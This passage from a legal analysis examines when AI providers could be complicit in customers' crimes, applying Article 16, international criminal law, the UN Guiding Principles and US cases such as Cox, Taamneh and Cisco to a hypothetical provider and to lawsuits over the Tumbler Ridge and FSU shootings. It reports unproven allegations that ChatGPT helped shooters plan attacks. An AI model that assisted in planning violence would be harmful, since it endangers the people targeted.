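The 1,800 refusals suggest that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked, but each one was also an automated sign of trouble, and the plaintiffs can ask why so many didn't lead someone to look again. OpenAI also says that more than 10,000 messages didn't mention the school or any plaintiff. This is a good answer to a claim based on a therapist's duty, which concerns an identifiable victim. It would matter less under the approach in *Orić*, where an accomplice must know the type of crime but not its place or victims.

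If Article 16 is applied by analogy, the plaintiffs' main difficulty is that OpenAI's knowledge and its help came at different times. Its reviewers knew about her first account, and the company stopped serving it. ChatGPT later helped her through a second account that, according to OpenAI, nobody there had connected to her. If that is right, nobody at OpenAI knew the company was still helping her. The decision not to call the police was a failure to act, which resembles Serbia's failure to prevent genocide more than complicity in it. The analysis would change if the evidence showed that an employee had recognised her on the second account, or that reviewers of the first had been practically certain of an attack while ChatGPT was still helping her.

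O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered it today. This doesn't mean that the reviewers knew in 2025 what the account's user would do, because OpenAI now acts on weaker evidence. It has loosened its criteria so that a case can qualify even if the user hasn't discussed a target, means and timing. But it still looks for a risk of imminent violence, which could exclude someone who is planning an attack months ahead, however credible the threat.

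The facts may become clearer soon. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, with tactical advice about weapons and explosives redacted (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion became public four days later. The court will hear arguments on dismissal on 11 February 2027. It has not ruled on liability, and the plaintiffs have not yet proved their allegations.

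### The Florida State University case

OpenAI has a simpler defence in lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known about the shooter's plans and that the law didn't require it to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A survivor has sued separately, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). These allegations are unproven too.

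OpenAI can't say the same about Van Rootselaar's first account, because its reviewers had examined it. In the Florida case, OpenAI also wouldn't have to show that it "could not have known" to avoid complicity under a test like Article 16. It would only have to show that nobody there knew. The stronger claim matters for negligence, and it depends on what the shooter wrote and whether a careful reader would have understood it.

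In both cases, individuals used OpenAI's own product, with no separate deployer, so OpenAI had direct access to what they typed about themselves and their plans. P, by contrast, receives requests from D's program and may never see anything the agency's officers write. But P has a contract with D and can ask what the program is for, whereas OpenAI can't question all of its hundreds of millions of users.

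### The incentive not to look

A common objection to a knowledge test is that it rewards companies for not monitoring how their models are used. The plaintiffs' most damaging allegation about Tumbler Ridge is that OpenAI rejected a recommendation from its own investigators. A company without investigators could not have faced that allegation. Geist (2026) points out in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that OpenAI did not take a hands-off approach, because it identified a risk and its employees discussed what to do.

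An accomplice is responsible for help given knowingly, so a provider that investigates, discovers abuse and promptly stops helping has not become complicit by investigating. The provider with the most to lose from investigating is one that would find abuse and keep helping anyway. An honest company may still worry about uncertain cases. Its reviewers might write a memo that puts the chance of abuse at 65% and recommends more checks, and a plaintiff could later present that memo as proof that the company knew.

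The doctrine of wilful blindness removes part of a company's incentive not to know how its model is used, but it applies only when the company avoids particular information, so it doesn't cover a company that never built a review system.

Under a duty to monitor, that company would be at fault for failing to look. United States law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it but does not require them to search for it, though many large companies do. A duty to monitor AI services would have to define how much monitoring is enough, and a breach would normally be closer to negligence than to complicity.

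Lawmakers could also protect companies that review in good faith. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, intermediaries don't lose their protection from liability merely because they voluntarily and diligently search for illegal content. A similar rule for AI providers could treat a reviewer's suspicion as not enough by itself to prove knowledge, and give the company a short time to investigate. It shouldn't protect a provider that confirms the abuse and lets it continue.

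More monitoring reduces users' privacy. Geist argues that a duty to report users to the police would encourage corporate surveillance, and that the same standards would presumably extend to emails, text messages and files stored online. If the threshold for reporting were so low that P sent the police every flag in the flagging example, it would report about ten harmless requests for each harmful one. Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities.

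Stored conversations can also become public. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law on the privacy of electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. In this case neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal the logs, and the user was dead. A living user has much more to lose if the provider keeps conversations that set off a false alarm.

### What P knows in each variant

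In the office-work variant, P makes no significant contribution and also lacks the required knowledge. P knows that D's staff write emails and summarise contracts. Even if P's managers had read about the torture in a newspaper, they would have no reason to think these documents helped the agency find anyone.

In the location variant, P may learn from its logs that D's program locates people, and from a customer check that D sells to a security agency. P would then know a lot about how its model is used but nothing about the torture, so it wouldn't meet the knowledge condition. If the agency's methods were notorious, perhaps P should have known about the torture, but that is not enough under Article 16. Under Milanovic's lower standard, P could be responsible only if someone at P had actually seen the risk.

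The engineers who adapt the model know much more about its purpose, since they have connected it to phone records and tested it on past searches. They can't plausibly doubt that the agency will use the outputs to find people. But they still have no report of torture, so the knowledge requirement for complicity isn't met in the adaptation variant either. If a credible report did arrive, P would need to learn little else to meet it.

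In the reports variant, P learns that the agency tortures people it finds using D's program. P already knows who D is and can check whether D's program still uses P's model. If several credible, recent reports reach the employees who decide about D's account, and those employees keep supplying locations, P meets the knowledge condition from then on. P doesn't become an accomplice to torture that resulted from earlier outputs, because nobody at P knew of the abuse when the model produced them. A single doubtful report would not be enough, but it would give P good reason to investigate before renewing the service.

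## Whether a rule for States can be applied to companies

In the reports variant, P's outputs contribute significantly to torture, and the employees who keep D's account open know it. A State that did the same would be an accomplice under Article 16 if the torture would also be wrongful had that State committed it. States can hardly dispute that this condition is met, because customary law forbids every State to torture. But P is a company, and most of the international rules that forbid the agency's conduct don't bind companies.

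### What carries over easily

Contribution and knowledge apply to companies without much difficulty. An address helps the agency find a man whether it comes from a company or an intelligence service, and a manager who has read a report of torture knows about it no matter who employs her. Companies add two complications.

A company can create subsidiaries and sell through them. According to the commentary in the United Nations collection, international law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, except where the separation is a device for fraud or evasion. If a subsidiary of P ran D's account, P could say that the subsidiary gave the help. This argument doesn't always work. The French cement company Lafarge paid armed groups in Syria through a local subsidiary, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and a Paris court still convicted the parent company of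 financing terrorism.

Knowledge can also be split between employees. At P, one employee may know about the torture while another knows what D's program does. Under the African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014, which would let an African court try companies for international crimes, a company can know something even if the information is divided among its staff. That rule would defeat P's excuse, but the protocol needs 15 ratifications to take effect, and few States have ratified it.

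### A condition designed for States

In its commentary, the Commission justifies the matching obligation by saying that "a State cannot do by another what it cannot do by itself". It follows that a State may help with what it could lawfully do alone. Suppose State B has promised State C by treaty to keep its tariffs low, and State A, which has made no such promise, helps B raise them. B breaks the treaty, but A isn't complicit, because A could lawfully have raised its own tariffs.

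Companies are in A's position under most of international law. A company that deletes a journalist's article from its own website usually breaks no international rule, although a government that deleted it might violate her freedom of expression. An analysis published by Just Security quotes Crawford's 2005 view that corporations acting independently "can only be held accountable in national courts", and largely under national law. It argues that organised armed groups have since acquired international duties, especially where they control territory. Companies seldom govern territory, so that argument gives little reason to think they have acquired the same duties.

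The matching condition is awkward to apply to torture, which the UN Convention against Torture defines as severe suffering that a public official inflicts, instigates or knowingly allows. If P's employees beat a man in P's basement without any official involvement, they would commit a serious crime under national law, but not torture as the Convention defines it. Read literally, the condition could therefore fail for P even though the agency's act is plainly torture. It makes more sense to imagine P's employee taking the interrogator's place in the agency's cell, with the agency still in charge. The employee's act would then be torture. The Convention also requires States to make it a crime for anyone to be complicit in torture.

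One could argue for dropping the condition when the accomplice is a company. The Commission's concern about holding States to treaties they never joined doesn't apply to companies, which don't choose which laws bind them. National criminal law often has no such condition. English courts, for example, have long been able to convict a private citizen of helping an official commit misconduct in public office, even though someone who holds no office couldn't commit that offence alone.

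However, the requirement of a matching obligation also limits which wrongs an accomplice can be responsible for. Without it, a provider that knowingly helped a trade ministry draft a tariff that broke a trade agreement would be complicit in the breach. Few people want AI companies to police tariffs, so any replacement for the requirement has to separate wrongs like torture from wrongs like breaking a trade agreement.

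### Possible repairs

A court could ask whether the act would be a crime if the company's own staff committed it. Torture, murder and kidnapping would pass this test almost everywhere, but the test doesn't work for wrongs that only governments can commit. For example, if the agency uses P's ranking to deny passports to 500 journalists, it may violate their right to leave the country, but P's staff couldn't commit the same act because they have no power to deny anyone a passport.

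The same test can also cover too much. Suppose an officer has good grounds for an arrest but doesn't tell the prisoner what they are. The arrest may breach human rights law as a result, and if P's staff had seized the same person, they would probably have committed kidnapping. A provider that knowingly helped with the arrest could then be an accomplice because of the officer's procedural mistake. A court would have to compare the reason the government's act was wrongful with the reason the company's act would be criminal, so the test is much less simple than it looks.

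Another fix is to limit the rule to international crimes, mainly genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. International law prohibits individuals from committing these, so P's managers would have the same duty wherever they worked. The limit would also exclude tariffs. But torture is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a war crime only if it is connected with an armed conflict. If the agency tortured three prisoners in peacetime, the torture would probably be neither.

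A legislature could instead write the missing duty into national law. A statute might list serious wrongs by governments, including torture and the persecution of journalists, and forbid companies from knowingly giving governments significant help in committing them. It could cover the passports and leave out the tariffs, and companies would know in advance what they must not do. This seems the best of the repairs, although it protects victims only where such a law has been passed and the country's courts have jurisdiction over the company.

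Contracts are a weaker substitute. P can make D promise that nobody will use the program for torture, but that promise gives D a duty, and the missing duty is P's. P could promise D that it will withdraw its model if P learns of abuse, but the agency's prisoners aren't parties to the contract and would often be unable to enforce it.

### How far the Srebrenica judgment helps

In its Srebrenica judgment, the International Court of Justice drew on Article 16 in assessing help given to a non-State group. According to the United Nations collection, the Court saw no reason "to make any distinction of substance" between complicity in genocide and aid or assistance under the article. The idea of knowing assistance is therefore useful beyond dealings between two States.

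But the accomplice in that case was still a State. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, points out that States tend to have more human rights and humanitarian duties than non-State groups, so the need for a matching obligation is unlikely to cause problems when a State helps such a group. When a company helps a State, the accomplice is the party with fewer duties. The Court was also interpreting the Genocide Convention, which expressly bans complicity, whereas no general treaty forbids companies to be complicit in States' wrongs.

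Lawyers disagree even about whether a State can be complicit in the wrongs of private groups in general. Varga finds no general rule that it can, and argues for developing one. The Just Security analysis argues more confidently that a State helping such groups already risks breaking the law. It cites Austria's statement that States supplying arms to Syrian opposition groups would be responsible if they knew of the groups' violations. The Srebrenica judgment therefore can't establish that a company is an accomplice when it helps a State. It does support using Article 16 to define what counts as help once some other law has prohibited the company's complicity.

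### Aiding and abetting in the criminal tribunals

International criminal law already prohibits complicity by the people who run companies. In 1946, a British military court tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The gas was a pesticide with lawful uses, but the court convicted Tesch and his deputy of supplying it knowing that the SS used it to kill people. The court's legal adviser said that knowledge alone couldn't make the firm's technician guilty if he had no influence over the supply, and the court acquitted him.

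The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda later developed a more general test. An accomplice's help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the accomplice must know that it assists the crime. As the Just Security analysis explains, the accomplice need not share the criminals' purpose. The analysis suggests that Article 16 may require less help than the tribunals' test, because the Commission called a significant contribution "sufficient" without saying that it was necessary. But criminal law covers more kinds of help, since moral support can count as aiding and abetting but is generally not enough under Article 16.

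In 2013, the Yugoslavia tribunal briefly required proof that aid was "specifically directed" to the crimes, as opposed to the wider war effort. Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav Army's chief of staff, had overseen support for the Bosnian Serb army during the siege of Sarajevo and the Srebrenica killings, and the tribunal's appeal judges acquitted him because the prosecution hadn't proved this. Later that year, the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the requirement when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president. In 2014, a differently composed panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected it too, in *Šainović*.

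The argument for requiring specific direction is that armies fighting lawful wars often include some soldiers who commit crimes. Without the requirement, anyone who kept supplying such an army after learning of those crimes might be criminally liable. But the law already excludes much ordinary support by requiring that it have a substantial effect on the crimes and that the supplier know this. Requiring specific direction would also protect knowing suppliers merely because their products have innocent uses. A provider of a general-purpose model could nearly always rely on that requirement to avoid liability unless its staff had adapted the model to the crime.

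### Purpose in the Rome Statute

If the purpose requirement in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court means an accomplice must want the crime to happen, a manager at P who renews D's contract only for the money isn't guilty of aiding the crime, even if she has read every report.

Some lawyers interpret the requirement less strictly, relying on the Statute's general definition of intent, which includes awareness that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. That is close to Milanovic's indirect intent. However, the general definition applies unless the Statute provides otherwise, and the word "purpose" seems to do so.

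A separate provision covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, if they know that the group intends to commit it. In 2014, the Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under this provision, partly for helping to supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. A manager who knew that a group of officers planned to torture prisoners might be liable on the same basis, even if she did not want them to do it. The purpose requirement may therefore protect knowing suppliers less than it first appears to.

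The Court can try only human beings, so it could not try P. It could try P's managers if their conduct fell within its jurisdiction and the torture was an international crime.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies themselves. Their test is whether a company is involved in harm to people's rights. This avoids the problem of the matching obligation, because it doesn't matter that the relevant treaty binds only States. But the Principles aren't binding law, and nobody can sue a company simply for failing to follow them.

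They distinguish three kinds of involvement. A company causes harm if its own conduct produces the harm. It contributes if it helps or encourages someone else to do harm. It is directly linked to harm if it hasn't contributed but its products or services are connected with the harm through a business relationship.

Under the Principles, a company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. If it is only linked to the harm through its business partners, it should use its influence over them to prevent or reduce the harm, but it isn't expected to provide a remedy itself. If it lacks influence, it should try to gain some or consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do.

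Contribution and linkage can be hard to tell apart. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, described a continuum between them. A company's position on it depends on how far the company enabled the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. A company that should have known about torture might therefore have contributed to it under the Principles, even though it wouldn't be an accomplice under Article 16. A company's position can also change while its product stays the same. The UN human rights office advised in 2017 that a bank linked to continuing abuse could eventually become a contributor if it learned of the abuse and failed to take reasonable steps.

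The same office's B-Tech project applies the Principles to technology companies, including harm that results from how customers use their products. This makes it important for an AI provider to ask about risky uses before a sale and to keep enough influence to act afterwards. P has a lot of influence over D because it hosts the model, but a developer that publishes its weights would have to do more before release.

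### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Victims of abuses abroad have often tried to sue companies in American courts for aiding and abetting them. The most relevant case for an information supplier is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), which concerned China's persecution of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement it banned in 1999. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, helped China build a surveillance system called the Golden Shield.

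According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, and Cisco competed for the work knowing that the government wanted the system for a violent campaign against Falun Gong. Cisco engineers in California allegedly designed tools to identify individual practitioners from their internet activity, and later maintained and expanded the system. The plaintiffs say the authorities used it to find people whom they then tortured. Interrogators also allegedly threatened prisoners using information about their families, much as in Milanovic's example. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

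The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for certain violations of international law. On 23 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three that judges may not create new rights to sue under it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that creating such rights is Congress's job, and that these lawsuits inevitably affect foreign policy. The ruling left in place three eighteenth-century claims, which concern piracy, ambassadors and promises of safe passage. Since the plaintiffs had no right to sue for the underlying abuses, they couldn't sue Cisco for aiding and abetting those abuses.

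One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight Justices agreed that this doesn't include aiding and abetting, and most of them found that "subjects" requires a closer causal connection. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed. She thought, for example, that an informant who reveals sensitive information about a victim so that the torturer can exploit the victim's weaknesses has subjected the victim to torture.

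Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Sotomayor's dissent on the Alien Tort Statute. Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling a 2004 precedent without admitting it, and argued that courts could consider foreign policy case by case. Congress and the executive had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, so she doubted that a lawsuit against an American company would damage relations with China much further.

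The ruling does little to define complicity. According to the dissent, Cisco didn't dispute before the Court that international law recognises aiding and abetting. The lower court had found that rule sufficiently definite and universal, and the majority reversed its decision without rejecting that finding. The majority didn't need to decide how much Cisco's technology had contributed or what its executives knew. The ruling concerned the right to sue, so a provider would be wrong to cite it as proof that selling surveillance technology isn't complicity.

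The practical effect is still large because virtually all claims against companies under the statute alleged aiding and abetting, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). Few plaintiffs won even before the ruling. A study cited in the dissent counted 300 lawsuits by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. But the Court's majority acknowledged that many others had ended in large settlements, so victims have lost bargaining power as well as the chance of a judgment.

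Defendants in other cases quickly tried to use the decision. In July, the military contractor CACI (2026) asked a federal appeals court to throw out a judgment holding it liable for its employees' alleged part in a conspiracy to abuse detainees in Iraq. Scheffer (2026), who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, fears in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that some companies will now see an incentive to profit from abuses abroad, but he notes that victims can still bring claims in state courts and other countries.

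### French prosecutions

France is the most important place to watch for criminal cases against companies. French law makes it a crime to knowingly help with an offence, and a company can be criminally responsible for what its representatives do on its behalf. In 2021, France's highest court ruled in the Lafarge case that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know that the principals are committing or about to commit them, and must facilitate them. Under that ruling, the accomplice need not share the principals' aims, so a purely commercial motive is no defence.

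The case closest to P's is that of Amesys, a French company that agreed in 2007 to sell surveillance technology to Libya under Muammar Gaddafi. Two human rights organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2011, and prosecutors initially opposed an investigation. FIDH, one of the complainants, explains that French courts could hear the case even though the torturers and victims were Libyan, because the Convention against Torture allows such jurisdiction and Amesys was based in France.

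Five Libyans told investigators in 2013 that the authorities had tortured them after identifying them through their electronic communications. A sixth later described being interrogated about messages he had exchanged before his arrest in 2009. Investigators also obtained Libyan security files showing that officials tracked opponents by email address. If the evidence ties these records to the Amesys system, it would connect the technology to particular victims as well as to the brutal government that bought it.

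Investigating judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture in 2021. In November 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives but dismissed those against the employees, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. The charges mean only that the judges found serious or consistent evidence against the accused, who may still be acquitted or never stand trial. FIDH therefore went too far when it said the decision showed that surveillance companies could no longer hide behind alleged ignorance. Kingsley Napley (2026) still listed the case as under way in May 2026, 15 years after the complaint. A separate investigation, opened in 2017, concerns surveillance technology that Amesys's successor, Nexa Technologies, sold to Egypt.

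The Lafarge case has gone further, but on different charges. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted the company of financing terrorism and violating sanctions, and fined it €1.125 million. It found that Lafarge had paid almost €5.6 million to armed groups and intermediaries to keep its Syrian factory running. Dumont (2026) writes in *The Lafarge Judgement's Influence on International Criminal Law* that this appears to be France's first conviction of a company for financing terrorist organisations.

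The terrorist-financing case against Lafarge isn't a precedent for complicity in torture, because prosecutors don't need to show that the funding contributed to any particular attack. *War and business* reports that a separate investigation of Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity is continuing. That investigation would be a much better test.

More cases may follow. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Progress and pushback* describes a complaint in France accusing TotalEnergies of complicity in war crimes in Mozambique, and another accusing Airbnb and Booking.com of complicity in Israel's occupation of Palestinian territories by listing properties in settlements. In some other countries, prosecutors may not be able to charge the company itself. Kingsley Napley notes that Sweden can prosecute only individuals. In a Swedish case over the oil company Lundin's business in Sudan,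 prosecutors have sought prison sentences for two former executives, but only a fine and the confiscation of about €117 million in profits for the company.

### When a State controls the provider

Under Article 8, a State is responsible for the conduct of a company that acts on the State's instructions or under its direction or control. The commentary in the United Nations collection adds that the instructions, direction or control must relate to the conduct that broke international law. Owning or creating the company isn't enough.

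The International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of this test in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and helped them choose targets, but the Court found that this didn't make it responsible for all of their violations. By the same reasoning, a government that funds P or buys most of its services doesn't thereby control every output. But if officials told P's engineers to locate listed dissidents so that the police could detain them unlawfully, the State would be responsible for the engineers' work.

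Article 16 could also apply to P's help without analogy. Suppose P's home government instructs it to provide the model to an allied State's agency, and officials know that the agency will use it to find people and torture them. P's help would count as the home State's help. The home State has its own duty not to torture, so Article 16's requirement of a matching obligation would be met, and the home State would be complicit. P wouldn't escape responsibility by following orders, but its own liability would depend on national or criminal law.

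### The standards applied to P

The table assumes that the agency's torture amounts to an international crime. The first two tests apply to P's staff, and the Guiding Principles apply to P itself.

| Variant | Knowledge and substantial effect | Purpose of facilitating the crime | UN Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Neither | No | Probably not even linked |
| Location | Effect but no knowledge | No | Linked, or contributing if P should have known |
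| Adaptation | Greater effect but still no knowledge | No, because wanting to find people isn't wanting to torture them | Closer to contributing |
| Reports | Both, for staff who knowingly continue the service | Not if they want only the revenue | Contributing if P takes no reasonable steps |

In the reports variant, the manager who renews D's contract is at much greater risk of liability than an engineer who only knows about the torture. If the engineer can't influence the supply, he may be in the same position as Tesch's technician. That defence is weaker if he can restrict D's access but decides not to.

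P itself could face prosecution in France if a French court had jurisdiction and P's representatives had knowingly continued the service on its behalf, even if their motive was to make money. In Sweden, the same evidence could lead to charges against the managers but not against P.

If the agency tortured only a few people in peacetime, its acts might not be international crimes, but States that have joined the Convention against Torture must still make complicity in torture an offence. If the agency used P's ranking only to deny journalists passports, international criminal law would probably not apply to P's staff. P would still have a responsibility to act under the Guiding Principles, but the journalists could take P to court only under a national law.

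## What national courts require before a supplier is liable

National law binds companies directly, so courts don't have to ask whether a rule for States suits a company. They also have long experience with suppliers whose customers commit crimes, including a mail-order pharmacy, gun makers, internet companies and the publisher of a murder manual. Many of the leading cases are American. US law calls knowing help with another person's crime or tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) aiding and abetting, and its conditions look much like those of Article 16. But American judges usually require more than knowledge to hold a supplier liable, especially one that treats all its customers alike.

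P's victims would first need a right to sue. After *Cisco v. Doe*, judges can't create one for them under the Alien Tort Statute, so the victims would have to find one in another federal statute or in the law of a US state or another country.

### The platforms and the nightclub attack

On 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov opened fire in the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, killing 39 people and injuring 69. The terrorist group ISIS claimed responsibility. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 US law that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS posts to people likely to be interested. They also alleged that the companies knew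 this and removed too little ISIS content.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which the court held a burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, liable after he killed a man during a break-in. She had kept the books for his stolen goods and taken payments from his buyers, but she wasn't present at the killing and may not have known about it. Under *Halberstam*, the person being helped must commit a wrong, and the helper must be generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful and must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong. Whether help is substantial depends on the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the helper's state of mind.

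Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, warned judges not to use these factors as a checklist. Liability depends on whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong to help it succeed. The companies' general awareness that they played some role in ISIS's activities satisfied the second requirement but not the third.

Thomas explained that courts weigh help and knowledge together. When the help is slight or routine, the plaintiff needs stronger evidence of the helper's state of mind, but a court can more readily infer conscious participation from help that is direct and extraordinary. A taxi driver who drops a robber at a bank is an accomplice only if there is good evidence that he knew the plan and meant to help. A court would need much less separate evidence of intent for someone who spends all night drilling into the vault for the robber.

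Article 16 has no such scale, so even a very large contribution doesn't make up for too little knowledge. Even on the American scale, the assistance must still be "knowing". In the adaptation variant, the engineers' work would make it easier for a court to infer that P took part consciously, but nobody at P has any report of torture to support that inference.

The claim against the social media companies was weak both on their conduct and on its link to the attack. The companies treated ISIS like their other users, and their algorithms matched any content with anyone likely to view it. The family didn't allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that Masharipov had used them at all. The companies had at most "stood back and watched", and the family couldn't identify any duty to remove the group's accounts. If the claim had succeeded, Thomas wrote, the companies would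 have been liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

He allowed that a supplier might be liable in other cases, such as when it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. A platform that deliberately promoted one group's posts might also be liable.

P's model would be much more closely linked to the victims' injuries than the platforms were to Alassaf's death, because the agency used the model's outputs to find the victims. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also allege a close link. P could reply that its model answers D as it answers everyone else, much as the platforms' algorithms treated all content alike. That argument helps P less than it helped the platforms, because the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that they did little more than transmit what users posted, whereas P's model works out a location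 that the agency didn't have.

American law can also reach further than Article 16. In *Halberstam*, Hamilton knew she was helping with property crimes, and the court held her liable for the killing because violence was a foreseeable risk of burglary. Suppose P's managers know that the agency kidnaps people but not that it tortures them. By analogy with Article 16, P would be complicit only in the kidnappings. Under *Halberstam*, a court could also hold P liable for the torture if it was a foreseeable risk of the kidnappings.

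### Ordinary sales to known wrongdoers

In 2021, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels. A US statute blocks most lawsuits over the criminal use of guns, but makes an exception if the manufacturer knowingly broke a gun law and thereby caused the harm. Mexico therefore argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers. It said that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to traffickers, and that the manufacturers knew who these dealers were and kept supplying them for profit.

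The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that illegal gun sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But knowing that some buyers will misuse its goods doesn't make a merchant liable for every misuse. The case is close to the reports variant, with locations in place of guns.

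Mexico's complaint failed to identify any particular illegal sale or name any of the rogue dealers as principals. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, which sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to believe that the manufacturers kept track of what individual dealers did. Kagan also wrote that it was "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting.

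She contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which was at least 300 times as much by weight. It also gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even though federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

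P falls between the pharmacy and the gun makers. Like the gun makers, it sells a standard product through an intermediary. But in the reports variant it knows who the intermediary and the principal are, and its victims could point to particular detentions. P also stays involved after the sale, because its computers work out each new location, whereas a gun maker has nothing more to do with a rifle it has sold. An American court could reasonably decide either way, and P's best argument would be Kagan's doubt about ordinary sales to known offenders.

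P would lose much of that argument if, after the reports arrived, it offered D a discount for more location requests, assigned engineers to improve the results, or gave D other special treatment. The pharmacy had both received warnings and encouraged its customer to buy more. P's position would be much weaker than in the adaptation variant, where it gives special help without a warning, or the reports variant, where it has the warning but gives only standard service.

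### More than 163,000 notices

Sony and other music companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to detect people who shared songs illegally online. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had apparently used to do this. Cox responded to notices with warnings and suspensions, and could terminate a subscriber after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its system had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it.

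A jury ordered Cox Communications to pay $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to copyright infringement, because it had kept serving internet connections it knew people used to infringe. On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), though two Justices gave different reasons.

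Thomas, writing for the other seven, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as file-sharing companies did when they promoted their software as a tool for copying music, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox did neither, since it discouraged infringement and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing that some subscribers infringed was not enough to make Cox liable.

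Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected a test based on "knowledge plus material contribution", which is almost the wording international lawyers use for Article 16. The Court has moved well away from that standard, at least in copyright.

### The concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to inducement and tailored services. In her view, the Court's earlier copyright cases had not ruled out other theories, including aiding and abetting. She also thought the majority had made pointless a 1998 statute that protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. A provider that faces no liability doesn't need that protection. Under the new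 rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability even if the customer announced that a rival had cut him off because he had pirated for years.

Thomas replied that the 1998 statute creates defences and doesn't impose liability on anyone. The statute also provides that a company's failure to qualify for this protection mustn't count against its other defences. This answers the argument that Congress made Cox liable, but doesn't explain what incentive Cox still has to follow such a policy.

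Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox intended to aid infringement, and she defined intent more broadly than the majority. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court can find that he intended to help even if he didn't want anyone to be shot. This standard is very close to Milanovic's indirect intent and would make American aiding and abetting resemble Article 16, but only two Justices endorsed it in *Cox*. In *Smith & Wesson*, Kagan used an older formula, which requires an accomplice to take part in the crime as something "he wishes to bring about". A court could read that as requiring him to desire the crime, or it could agree with Sotomayor that practical certainty is good evidence of such a wish.

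Cox still wasn't liable under her test, because a notice identified only a connection. The infringer might have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of the connections belonged to regional internet companies with thousands of customers. P knows much more in the reports variant, because D's program serves an agency that P can identify. A developer that publishes its model's weights will usually know even less than Cox did.

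### What *Cox* decides and what AI companies may argue

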